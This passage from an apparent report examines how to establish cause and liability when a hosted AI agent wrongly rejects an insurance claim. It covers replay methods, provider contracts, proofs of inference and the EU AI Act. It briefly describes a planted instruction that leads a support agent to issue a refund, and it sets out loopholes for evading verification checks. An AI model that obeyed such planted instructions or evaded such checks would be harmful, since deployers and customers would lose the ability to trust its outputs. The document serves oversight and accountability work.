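A log can also store hashes instead of the text itself. The safety analysis tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) logs only hashes of prompts and responses by default, along with details such as the time, model and settings. If the customer later produces a copy of the text, its hash can confirm that the copy is genuine. Without a copy, the insurer can neither inspect nor replay the decision. Plain hashes also give little privacy for short answers, because anyone can hash "reject" and "approve" and see which one matches.

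A legal hold, which suspends deletion while a dispute is open, can protect the evidence. In NovaFabric, an active hold stops the software from destroying the encryption key for personal data. But someone has to place the hold before the deletion. If the insurer had erased its March claims in June, a hold placed after the September complaint would have been too late to save them.

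## Finding the cause of a decision and who answers for it

Even if the insurer has a complete and unaltered record of the storm claim, the investigator still has to work out why the agent rejected the claim instead of paying it. This is called causal attribution. The weather page was a cause if a different page would have led the agent to pay, or at least made payment more likely.

Responsibility is separate from cause and concerns who must explain the decision, correct it or compensate the customer. If the weather service reported a gust of 71 kilometres an hour when the true speed was 78, the service caused the error, but the insurer still owes the customer 4,200 euros under the policy.

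### Changing one step and running the agent again

The step that carries out a harmful action is often not the step that went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but the mistake was the decision just before it. Language models are unreliable at finding such mistakes in the record. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs that Shah cites, the best language-model judge picked the right step only about 14% of the time.

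Shah's tool looks for the cause by experiment:

1. It restores the exact text that the model had before a chosen step, including the system prompt, the tool list and the history.
2. It keeps the earlier steps as they were and has the same model write the chosen step again.
3. It lets the agent continue from there to a new outcome.
4. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original result.

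The tool can also force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history or swap in another model from the chosen step onwards.

Suppose that in the storm claim, the agent asked for the weather on the wrong day and so read a page listing 71 when the right page listed 78. The investigator restarts the agent at each of its three replies, 100 times each, with these invented results:

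| Reply written again | Rejections in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| First (asks for the policy) | 20 |
| Second (asks for the weather) | 20 |
| Third (gives the verdict) | 100 |

Regenerating the verdict changes nothing, because the model still has the wrong page. Regenerating the weather request usually saves the claim. Regenerating the policy request saves it just as often, even though that request was harmless. This happens because every later step runs again, including the weather lookup. The size of the effect therefore cannot identify the cause. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step where regenerating still changes the outcome, which here is the weather request.

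Researchers don't agree on this rule. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest responsible step instead. If the first reply had already mentioned the wrong date and the second had copied it, the two rules could pick different replies. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), even human labels of the decisive step are often ambiguous.

Rewriting a step also misses any mistake that the model makes every time. If the insurer's system prompt contained the wrong wind threshold, the agent could reject a valid claim however often it rewrote its replies, and no step would seem to matter. The investigator would have to edit the prompt to find the cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) similarly replaces a step with a corrected version, reruns the later steps and counts the step as responsible if the outcome changes.

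Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. Suppose a wrong rejection occurs only if the agent asks for the wrong day and then overlooks the date on the page, and that each mistake recurs 30% of the time when its step is rerun. Rerunning both steps lowers the rejection rate from 100% to 9%, a fall of 91 percentage points. Rerunning either step while keeping the mistake in the other lowers the rate to 30%, a fall of 70 points. Adding the two separate falls gives 140 points, which is more than the 91 points the mistakes account for together.

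The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each step's effect over both situations. A step accounts for 70 points when the other mistake is held in place and 21 points (30% minus 9%) when the other step runs freely. Each step's share is therefore 45.5 points, and the two shares add up to 91. In a simulation with the same total, Shah's tool estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing for an irrelevant third step.

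Shah tested the tool only on simulated processes with a planted cause, and the demonstrations used simulated tools, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown. To use it on the storm claim, the insurer would also need the weather page for every day the agent might look up.

Hosted models limit the method further. Because the same text can still produce a different reply, Shah reports how often the replayed action matches the recorded one. A local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, did replay exactly. Random variation is manageable because the method compares rates, and more runs make those rates more precise. A change to the served system is a bigger problem because the method assumes the same model generates the step again. If the September system differs from the March one, a fall from 100 rejections to 20 may be due to the new system rather than the weather request.

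*SIRCA* (2026) combines a language model's judgement with fixed rules to search a recorded run for the cause. An investigator could use such a method after the March system was gone, but would again rely partly on a language model's reading of the record.

### How much a change to the system explains

Now suppose that the provider silently changed the served system a few days before the March decision and that the investigator can still run both versions. With the March inputs, the old system rejects the claim in 12 of 100 reruns and the new one in 31 of 100 (again, the figures are invented). The excess fraction is the share of the new system's rejections that exceeds the old system's rate:

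$$\frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{0.31 - 0.12}{0.31} = 0.61$$

Concluding that there is a 61% probability that this customer would have been paid without the change requires two assumptions. The first is that the reruns differ only in the system used and that the new system decided the claim. The second is that the change never turned a rejection into an approval.

An example with 100 occasions on which both systems decide the claim shows why the second assumption matters. The old system rejects the claim on 12 of them and the new system on 31. If the change only ever added rejections, the 31 include all 12 of the old ones, and the other 19 would not have happened without the change. The probability that the change was necessary for a rejection is then 19/31, or 61%. If the change also turned 5 of the old rejections into approvals, only 7 of the 31 would have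 happened anyway, and the probability is 24/31, or 77%. If the two systems' random draws are unrelated, it is 88%, because the old system approves the claim that often whatever the new one decides. The true probability is therefore at least 61%, but reruns cannot show how much higher it is.

A hundred reruns also measure each rate only roughly. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the excess fraction runs from 29% to 79%, so a civil court that asks whether something is more likely than not could not safely conclude from these reruns alone that the change made the difference. With 1,000 reruns of each system and the same rates, the interval would be 53% to 68%, entirely above one half.

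If the provider has deleted the old system, the investigator can still measure the new rate of 31% but not the old rate of 12%. The excess fraction could then be anywhere from zero, if the old rate was also 31%, to 100%, if the old rate was zero. More reruns of the new system can't narrow that range, but stored reruns from before the change would let the investigator estimate the old rate. The insurer's past rejection rate for storm claims would be a poor substitute because claims vary from one storm to the next.

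Several causes can each be necessary for the same outcome, so their probabilities of being necessary need not add up to 100%, and even exact figures can't be read as shares of the blame. For example, the probability that the change was necessary for the rejection might have been 61%, while the probability for the insurer's decision to send letters without checking them was 90%, because a claims handler would usually have caught the mistake.

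### Whether anyone can answer for an output that nobody can reproduce

An insurer might argue that it cannot answer for the March letter at all:

1. To answer for an output, someone must be able to explain why the system produced it.
2. An explanation has to identify the cause.
3. Identifying the cause requires reproducing the output.
4. Nobody can reproduce the March output.
5. Therefore nobody can answer for it.

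The third premise is false, because an investigator with the saved weather page can identify a wrong input without running anything. Causal experiments compare how often an outcome occurs under different conditions, so they don't need an exact repetition either. But they need a system to run, so losing the March system is a much more serious obstacle than its randomness.

The first premise is too narrow, because answering for a decision can also mean correcting it or paying for the harm. Employers already do this for decisions that nobody can repeat. If a claims handler rejected a valid claim and then left the company, the insurer would still have to pay. Although a handler can be questioned, the insurer's obligation doesn't depend on their explanation, which may also be mistaken.

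Product liability similarly separates compensation from explanation. If a bottle explodes in someone's hand, nobody can make the same bottle explode again, yet the manufacturer may have to compensate the injured person even if it took reasonable care. The comparison is limited because the injured person usually has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, and these laws generally cover injury and property damage rather than purely financial losses such as an unpaid claim.

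Responsibility for known risks fits the insurer's situation more closely. Suppose the insurer's tests show that the agent wrongly rejects 5% of valid claims, and the insurer sends the agent's letters without review. It can't predict which customers will get a wrong letter, but it knows that some will. It chose in advance to accept those errors, and an investigator can examine that choice without reproducing any of the agent's outputs. Excusing companies when outputs can't be repeated would also give them a reason to choose erratic systems and keep poor records.

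Two rulings on chatbots support this view. The better known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

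Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and the tribunal had no model name or version. It did not need to rerun the chatbot, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the company's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

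Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, came much closer to the argument above in a case that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany decided on 12 May 2026. Its chatbot had falsely told users that the company's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, the training data, missing safeguards or a combination had caused the answers. The court still held the company responsible, reasoning that it operated the chatbot and had enough control over it, since it had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding an instruction and a keyword filter.

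Neither ruling settles the law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) calls the Air Canada case "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the Hamm judgment as not final in June 2026, with permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The Hamm court ordered the company to stop making the false statements, which is different from compensating a customer for a loss.

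### Whether the deployer should always answer

These rulings might suggest that deployers answer for whatever their tools do because they chose them. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a possible trend towards effectively strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for what chatbots on companies' own websites tell consumers. Such liability would go further than *Moffatt*, in which the tribunal relied on a lack of reasonable care.

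The rule is justified where the customer is concerned. The insurer chose the model, saves money by using it and decides whether anyone reads the letters. The customer has a contract only with the insurer and may not know which provider it uses. If a silent change excused the insurer, the customer would have to pursue the provider over a change that even the insurer could barely prove.

An undisclosed change makes the word "always" harder to defend. Suppose the insurer pinned a snapshot, tested it in February and checked it every week. On a Monday in March, a fault in the provider's servers raised the rejection rate from 12% to 31%, and the insurer sent the letter on Tuesday. The insurer must still pay a valid claim, because its duty under the policy doesn't depend on how careful it was. But it would be unfair to call its choice of model careless. The Hamm court's point about control is also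 weaker here, because the insurer couldn't correct a fault it had no way of knowing about. However, it did control whether a person read rejections before they went out, and it knew the model's answers varied.

The insurer can therefore be fully answerable to the customer while the provider bears some or all of the final cost. Making the provider pay also gives it more reason to disclose changes to the model, which only the provider knows about when they happen.

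None of these rulings concerned a silent change by a separate provider. In 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false AI-generated answers in its search results (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*), but Google had both developed and operated the system. Lucia Dorian of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects courts to place the risk at first on companies that use AI, particularly in disputes with consumers, and expects more complicated disputes when one company develops a tool and another uses it.

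Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so an insurer could point to a provider's silent change.

### What provider contracts cover

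The contract between the insurer and its provider largely determines which of them pays. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 shows how such a contract can allocate the risk.

| Subject | Term | Consequence for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | OpenAI may update the service. It notifies customers of updates that materially reduce functionality, and they then have five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination | A higher rejection rate might not count as reduced functionality |
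| Accuracy | The customer alone is responsible for evaluating outputs for its purpose | OpenAI could point to the unread letters |
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation in all material respects, and is otherwise "as is" | Nothing guarantees a correct verdict |
| Claims by others | The customer covers OpenAI's costs from claims related to the customer's application | If the policyholder sued OpenAI, the insurer might have to pay |
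| Liability | Generally no lost profits or indirect losses, and a total limit of 12 months' fees | The insurer might recover only part of its loss |

If the documentation promises that a dated model name always refers to the same weights, silently replacing those weights might breach the agreement's warranty. It would be harder to argue that a fault in the router or the serving software broke that promise.

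Suppose the insurer pays the provider 60,000 euros a year and the March fault causes 1,900 extra rejections. Rechecking those claims at 50 euros each would cost 95,000 euros, so even if the provider accepted full blame, the 60,000-euro limit would leave the insurer 35,000 euros short. The limit does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or each side's duty to cover claims by others, so there is no cap on what the insurer may have to pay towards OpenAI's costs from such claims.

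OpenAI has since replaced this agreement with a version that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The 12-month limit remains, according to the site's machine-written summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, override the main agreement where the two conflict. They protect API customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, but this protection doesn't cover a wrongly rejected insurance claim.

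The 17 June 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms lets the company suspend access without liability if it finds a security or compliance problem, according to ConductAtlas's *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Both companies require binding arbitration. Because arbitration is usually private, a dispute between an insurer and its provider over a silent change might never produce a public ruling that others could follow.

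### Sharing accountability along the supply chain

Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose that each company in the supply chain should be accountable for its own contribution. A model developer would supply documentation, test results and safety guarantees, and contracts would let application developers rely on them. Independent auditors could check the claims at each stage, and buyers could require these audits before buying, without waiting for new laws. In the storm claim, the provider would answer for whether it kept its promises about the model and disclosed changes. The insurer would answer for its prompt, its tests and its decision to send letters without review.

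This arrangement gives each duty to a company that can carry it out. The insurer can't repair the provider's router, and the provider doesn't know what wind speed the policy requires. Percy and d'Avila Garcez also want all parties to monitor outcomes after a system goes into use, because earlier tests miss some failures. Although model developers can often see and fix a problem fastest, Percy and d'Avila Garcez don't think this relieves the other parties of their duties.

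They warn against making people responsible without giving them real power to intervene. Their example is a therapist who supervises several AI systems and takes over only when an output matches a list of warning signs. An insurer could create the same problem by having one employee sign hundreds of rejection letters an hour, which would identify someone to blame without making the letters more accurate.

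Shared accountability is difficult mainly because each party can blame another, and all of them may be telling the truth. Suppose the March rejection happened only because the provider's new model applied wind thresholds more rigidly and the insurer's prompt did not allow for measurement error. The insurer can show that the old model would have approved the claim with the same prompt, and the provider can show that the new model would have approved it with a better one. The Shapley value could divide the causal effect between the two parties, but it can't determine whether the provider should have announced the change or the insurer should have written a more careful prompt.

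Current contracts make this worse. Percy and d'Avila Garcez rely on contracts to pass guarantees from developers to the companies that use their models. But OpenAI's 2025 agreement guaranteed little about outputs and made the customer responsible for checking them. Facchini found that no standard contract guarantees a stable model either.

The customer shouldn't have to wait for these companies to agree. The insurer could correct the decision and pay the customer first, then recover a share from the provider if the evidence supports it. But the insurer would have difficulty proving its case, because the provider holds the records of its own changes.

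The Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt with a smaller gap in the evidence in *Moffatt*. Air Canada was best placed to show what the reduced fare would have been, but it produced nothing, so the tribunal inferred that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of about 380 dollars per flight. An arbitrator could draw the same inference against a provider that refused to produce its change records for 12 March. The inference would be much less fair if the provider had deleted them under an ordinary retention schedule before anyone complained, so the insurer would do better to negotiate a right to the records when it signs the contract.

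## Proving which model produced an output

A contractual right to the provider's records would help the insurer, but the provider writes those records. Several research groups are developing proofs of inference, which would let an outsider check which model produced an output without trusting the provider.

### What a proof would establish

The provider has to prove that an output came from particular weights, input and settings. It first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights and settings. The commitment has to be binding, meaning nobody can find a second model with the same code, but it need not reveal the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) divides the procedure into setting public parameters, committing to a model, proving an answer and verifying the proof.

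Like an exact rerun, a proof that an answer came from a particular model wouldn't show that the rejection was right. It also wouldn't show that the model was safe or that its system prompt was acceptable. "Came from" needs a careful definition too. Under the one in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider proves that it holds a record of a computation leading from the request to the answer, but not which machine ran the computation.

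| Method | Committed beforehand | What the verifier needs | Whom or what the verifier still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Weights, settings and, for some checks, the seed | The weights, the full input and a suitable chip | Its own copy of the model and its allowance for rounding |
| Trusted hardware | Hashes of the software, weights and settings | The chip's signed statement and the expected hashes | The chip maker, and whoever inspected the software |
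| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and settings, in hidden form | The commitment, request, answer and proof | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof |

### Rerunning the model and allowing for rounding

Deterministic kernels would let a verifier demand an exact match, but few services use them. Recomputation checks therefore have to tolerate small numerical differences. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, do this by comparing numbers from inside the model:

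1. For every 32 tokens it generates, the provider takes the list of numbers that the model's last layer produced and keeps the 128 largest. Rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones.
2. It compresses their positions and values into 258 bytes, which it supplies with the answer.
3. The verifier runs the whole text through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it.
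4. It compares the two sets of numbers. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude), or if the remaining digits differ too much.

When chips and software differed, runs of the claimed model had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while runs of a substituted model had at least 125. The test made no errors, though Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing some of the same data. It took the provider an extra 0.26 milliseconds per token. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations was small, so the method may not detect a provider that uses 8-bit calculations to save computation.

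TOPLOC also has a loophole, which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. The verifier would find a perfect match if a provider had a cheap model write the rejection letter, then ran the finished text through the genuine model and sent the resulting numbers.

Token-DiFR, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, closes this loophole by checking the choice of each token. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed, it can generate the same random numbers and measure how far the provider's token fell short:

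$$\delta = (z_v + T g_v) - (z_c + T g_c)$$

Here *v* is the token the verifier would choose, *c* is the token the provider returned, *z* is a token's score, *g* is its random number and *T* is the temperature. Suppose the temperature is 1 in the storm claim, and the seed gives "reject" a random number of 0.1 and "approve" 1.0. The genuine model's scores of 3 and 2 produce totals of 3.1 and 3.0, so the verifier would choose "reject". A quantised model with scores of 2.8 and 2 would produce totals of 2.9 and 3.0 and return "approve", and *δ* would be 0.1. One such difference could be a rounding error, so the verifier averages over many tokens.

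When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR could distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's cache at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The insurer could therefore check a month of letters, but the few words of one verdict would rarely be enough. Activation-DiFR, a related method that compares compressed internal values, needed two tokens to detect the 4-bit version, but it doesn't check sampling, so it has the same loophole as TOPLOC.

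The verifier also has to decide which differences are harmless. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues excluded an honest software setup from their main comparison because its answers deviated about as much as those produced with the 8-bit cache. On mixed hardware, the basic version of the test also failed to detect that the same model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the provider, but someone has to fix the seed before the request. If the provider could choose it afterwards, it could try seeds until the model produced the verdict it wanted. An approval with a probability of 27% would take about four tries on average.

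### Hardware that signs for its software

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The program can add hashes of the model's weights and settings to the data that the hardware signs, and then sign each answer with a key that never leaves the protected area. A verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes with those the provider published.

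Confidential computing is the way to cover every answer with the least overhead. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work for Confidential.ai, tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, comparing runs on the same machine with the protection on and off. They measured a loss of about 1–3% with a well-configured system, but 30–40% with standard software settings.

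A signature is either valid or not, so this method has no statistical error rate. The risk is that someone breaks the hardware. Song points out that verifiers have to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets indirectly, for example from timing. The method also requires particular GPUs and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic has served Claude partly on TPUs, so the method could not cover all of Claude's traffic.

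A valid signature does not mean the software worked properly. Trusted hardware would have produced a valid signature for the buggy software behind Anthropic's dropped-token fault of August 2025.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret parts, in this case the weights. The provider commits to the weights, runs the model and expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials. The verifier can check these equations at random points instead of repeating the calculation. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the verifier picks one of 10<sup>18</sup> points at random, a false equation passes with probability at most one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Software usually derives the random points from a hash of the provider's messages, so anyone can check the proof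 later.

Such proofs have a reputation for being hopelessly slow, largely because of zkLLM, a 2024 system. Ong and colleagues cite 986 seconds to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion weights and 803 seconds to validate it, and extrapolate to 23 days and 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same two figures as the time to commit and the time to prove. The extrapolation seems to be wrong because it treats the figures as times for a single token. *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight per token, and at that rate 803 seconds covers about 2,000 tokens.

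The table applies the rates reported in *Sable* to 1,000 tokens from a model that uses 30 billion weights per token, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the number of weights.

| System | Picoseconds per weight and token | Time for the example | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 30.2 | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 0.48–0.75 | 14–23 seconds | No |
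| FlashProve (2026) | 0.56 | 17 seconds | Yes |

Part of the improvement comes from faster chips, and FlashProve's figure is for short texts of 1,024 tokens. *Sable* also did much worse on a model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

FlashProve, developed by Anthropic and outside researchers and described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is still a prototype. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song gives a similar range of 71 to 93 times, measured against the time an optimised server takes to read the same text in one pass. Generating text is slower than reading it, so the overhead would be lower relative to the time taken to generate a whole answer.

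A more basic problem is that FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic. When two tokens are nearly tied, the two versions may choose differently, leaving an honest provider unable to prove its own answer. Song's system, FlashProve-Next, is designed to avoid this. It records the computation that actually ran, then proves that a random sample of its parts is correct to within rounding error. In calibration tests on five models, it rejected none of about 3.8 million honest calculations.

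In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. With the default settings, just under half of the computation or of the tokens could be wrong and the proof could still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6. Song's main target is a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, and the paper explicitly excludes small changes to the output. Such a change could decide the storm claim, because replacing one token turns a rejection into an approval.

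FlashProve-Next is also at an early stage. Generating a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU, although checking one took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Song has not yet proved that this version hides everything it should.

### Full, statistical or no reproducibility

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes that every agent carry a certificate stating how reproducible its answers are. A "full" commitment means that the same input and seed will produce the same output, while a "statistical" commitment means that a rerun will match the original to at least a stated degree. An agent with no commitment loses one level of trust and can access less. An auditor would rerun the agent's recorded requests on the declared model and compare the answers.

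A full commitment is easy to test, since a single mismatch refutes it, but most current services could not honour one. The statistical commitment depends on Zhou's measure of similarity, the share of character positions at which two answers agree. Across nine models at temperature zero, two answers from the same model agreed on 54% of positions on average, while answers from different models agreed on 11.4%. Average same-model agreement ranged from 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5.

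These results don't support the thresholds. Zhou requires 10% agreement for prose, which is below the average for two different models, so a substituted model could often pass. Even at the best threshold in the data, 14.6%, the rates of failing the genuine model and passing a different one add up to 43%. Zhou also describes code-writing agents as perfectly deterministic, but elsewhere reports that some repeated code answers agreed on less than half of their characters. The paper reports 5,400 requests, but nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would make 9,000.

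Character matching is a poor way to compare decisions. "Your claim is rejected." and "Your claim is approved." agree in 17 of 23 positions, or 74%, so they would pass as the same answer.

Zhou also derives a limit on undetected substitution. If a model passes *n* randomly chosen checks, then with 99% confidence it would fail at most this share of similar requests:

$$\epsilon = 1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

For 50 checks, the limit is about 9%. The formula is sound, but it applies only to failures of the same similarity test, so it can't limit how often a substitute would reverse a verdict. A statistical commitment would be more useful if it specified the rate of matching verdicts or, where the auditor has the weights, used a measure such as Token-DiFR's.

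### The right weights with a different system prompt

Suppose the provider commits to its weights in February and silently adds an instruction in March to treat doubtful claims strictly. If the commitment covers only the weights, the provider can still give a valid proof for the March rejection, because the same weights produced it.

A verifier that reruns a request with the expected prompt may detect that hidden instructions were added to the original. When Ong and colleagues added such instructions to a model's prompt, at least 67 of the 128 exponents differed, even when the instruction was just to praise tacos. They expect smaller edits to be much harder to detect.

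Song proposes including the hidden prompt in the commitment. The provider would then have to publish a new commitment before using the new instruction, or its proofs would fail. The insurer would learn that something had changed, but not what. An auditor would have to read the instruction to judge whether it was acceptable, and could use the commitment to confirm that the provider had handed over the right text.

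The customer has the same problem with the insurer, because the insurer writes its own system prompt. The provider's proof is valid for any prompt the insurer sends, so the insurer should also timestamp a hash of its prompt.

### An output from before any commitment

The provider sent the rejection letter in March. Suppose it first published a commitment to its model's weights in June, then proved in September that those weights can produce the rejection from the March request. This is weak evidence that it used those weights in March, because it chose which weights to commit to after sending the letter, and many different models would sometimes reject this claim at a temperature of 1.

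If the insurer kept the 10,000 requests and replies for its other letters that week, and the provider kept its old weights, an auditor could calculate how probable the stored replies are under each candidate model. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that, without the original seeds, this kind of comparison needs about 5 to 10 times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantisation. Even at 20 tokens a reply, the insurer would have 200,000 tokens, which should be enough. The result would show which model fits the week as a whole, but a fault affecting one request in a hundred could still have caused this rejection.

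The dispute is easier to settle when the model is open. The developer's public release establishes what the weights were on a known date, so the auditor can test the host's stored answers against them even if the host made no commitment of its own.

### Whether closed-model providers could take part

TOPLOC and Token-DiFR require the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model, but the provider could use Token-DiFR on its own traffic. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that replaced 1% of a model's sampled tokens with a random choice among the top candidates, and Token-DiFR detected it on Llama 3.1 8B. A check like this might have exposed Anthropic's dropped-token fault sooner, although customers would still have had to trust the company's report.

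Trusted hardware keeps the weights secret and costs little, so it is the most practical option today for providers with suitable chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs also keep the weights secret, but they can leak other information. Song's current version reveals the rough dimensions of some models. If failures to produce a proof depend on the model's internal values, someone could send many requests and learn about those values from which ones fail. The system also doesn't cover separate safety classifiers, summaries of the model's reasoning or sampling settings chosen by the user, so a deployer would need other evidence for those.

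Someone also has to link the commitment to a model that people know something about. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a trusted registrar checks a model's declared structure and fixes its commitment before the model handles any requests. That system is for public models, but a closed provider could let an auditor do something similar in private. If the provider also published the commitment in its safety report, customers could check that they were getting answers from the model the provider had tested.

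Proving every answer would still be too expensive for most services, but a provider could commit to every model and prove only disputed answers. If each proof costs 80 times as much as reading the text, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 8% to the total cost of reading. The provider would have to keep its old weights and settings for as long as customers could complain, and the insurer would have to keep the exact request and reply.

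## What existing law requires of records, changes and explanations

So far the investigator has depended on the records that the insurer chose to keep and the changes that the provider chose to announce. A law could require the insurer to keep records and the provider to announce changes. In the EU, the main candidate is the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024 that sets stricter duties for riskier uses. Most of its duties on records and changes apply only to "high-risk" systems, and the system used for the storm claim almost certainly falls outside that category.

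### Whether the claims agent is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or because its use appears in Annex III. For insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, according to *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for European actuaries.

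The storm claim falls outside the high-risk category both because it concerns home insurance and because the task is claims handling. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the classification, published in May 2026, exclude systems used solely for claims management or product design, according to the law firm William Fry. Even a health insurer's claims agent would therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, unless it also set health premiums. This seems odd, since wrongly refusing an operation can do more harm than overpricing a policy.

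The draft is not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The newsletter also predicts that the text will shape how national authorities apply the test from 2027.

One duty in the Act did apply to the insurer in March. Since February 2025, every company that provides or deploys an AI system has had to ensure that its staff understand AI well enough for their work. In July 2026 the EU weakened this duty, so companies must support staff in developing that understanding but need not guarantee any level of it. Employees who knew how much a model's answers vary might have insisted on reading the rejection letters, but the duty would not have produced any record of the claim.

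A second invented example is closer to what the high-risk rules cover. Suppose the insurer also sells health insurance, and in January 2028 it starts using an agent built on a hosted model to assess applicants and set their premiums. On 12 March 2028 the agent quotes one applicant 90 euros a month. In September the applicant learns that a friend who gave the same answers pays 70, and complains.

### When the duties start

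The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The technical standards and national authorities that companies would have relied on were not ready. Compliance guides that give August 2026 as the deadline are out of date. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part and taking full effect in 2028.

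Systems already in use get a further exemption. If the insurer had started using the health agent in October 2027, the high-risk duties would apply only once the agent's design changed significantly after 2 December. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The exemption may not last long for an agent built on a hosted model, because the insurer has to move the agent to a new model when the provider retires the old one. The article exempts a system until there are "significant changes" in its design, and it is arguable whether a new model counts as one. The regulation's explanatory text, which is less authoritative, requires the design to remain "unchanged". If the provider replaced the weights without telling anyone, the insurer could lose the exemption without knowing it.

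### Building an agent or buying one

Under the Act, the "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. This includes a company that builds a system for its own use. An insurer that built the health agent itself would be both its provider (the "system provider" below) and its deployer, and the company that runs the model would only be a supplier.

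The duties shift if the insurer instead buys a finished pricing agent from the company that runs the model.

| Duty | Insurer builds the agent | Insurer buys the agent from the model's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system capable of logging | Insurer | Model's provider |
| Keep the logs | Insurer | Each company, for the logs it controls |
| Reassess the system after a substantial modification | Insurer | Model's provider |
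| Tell applicants that an AI system is involved | Insurer | Insurer |

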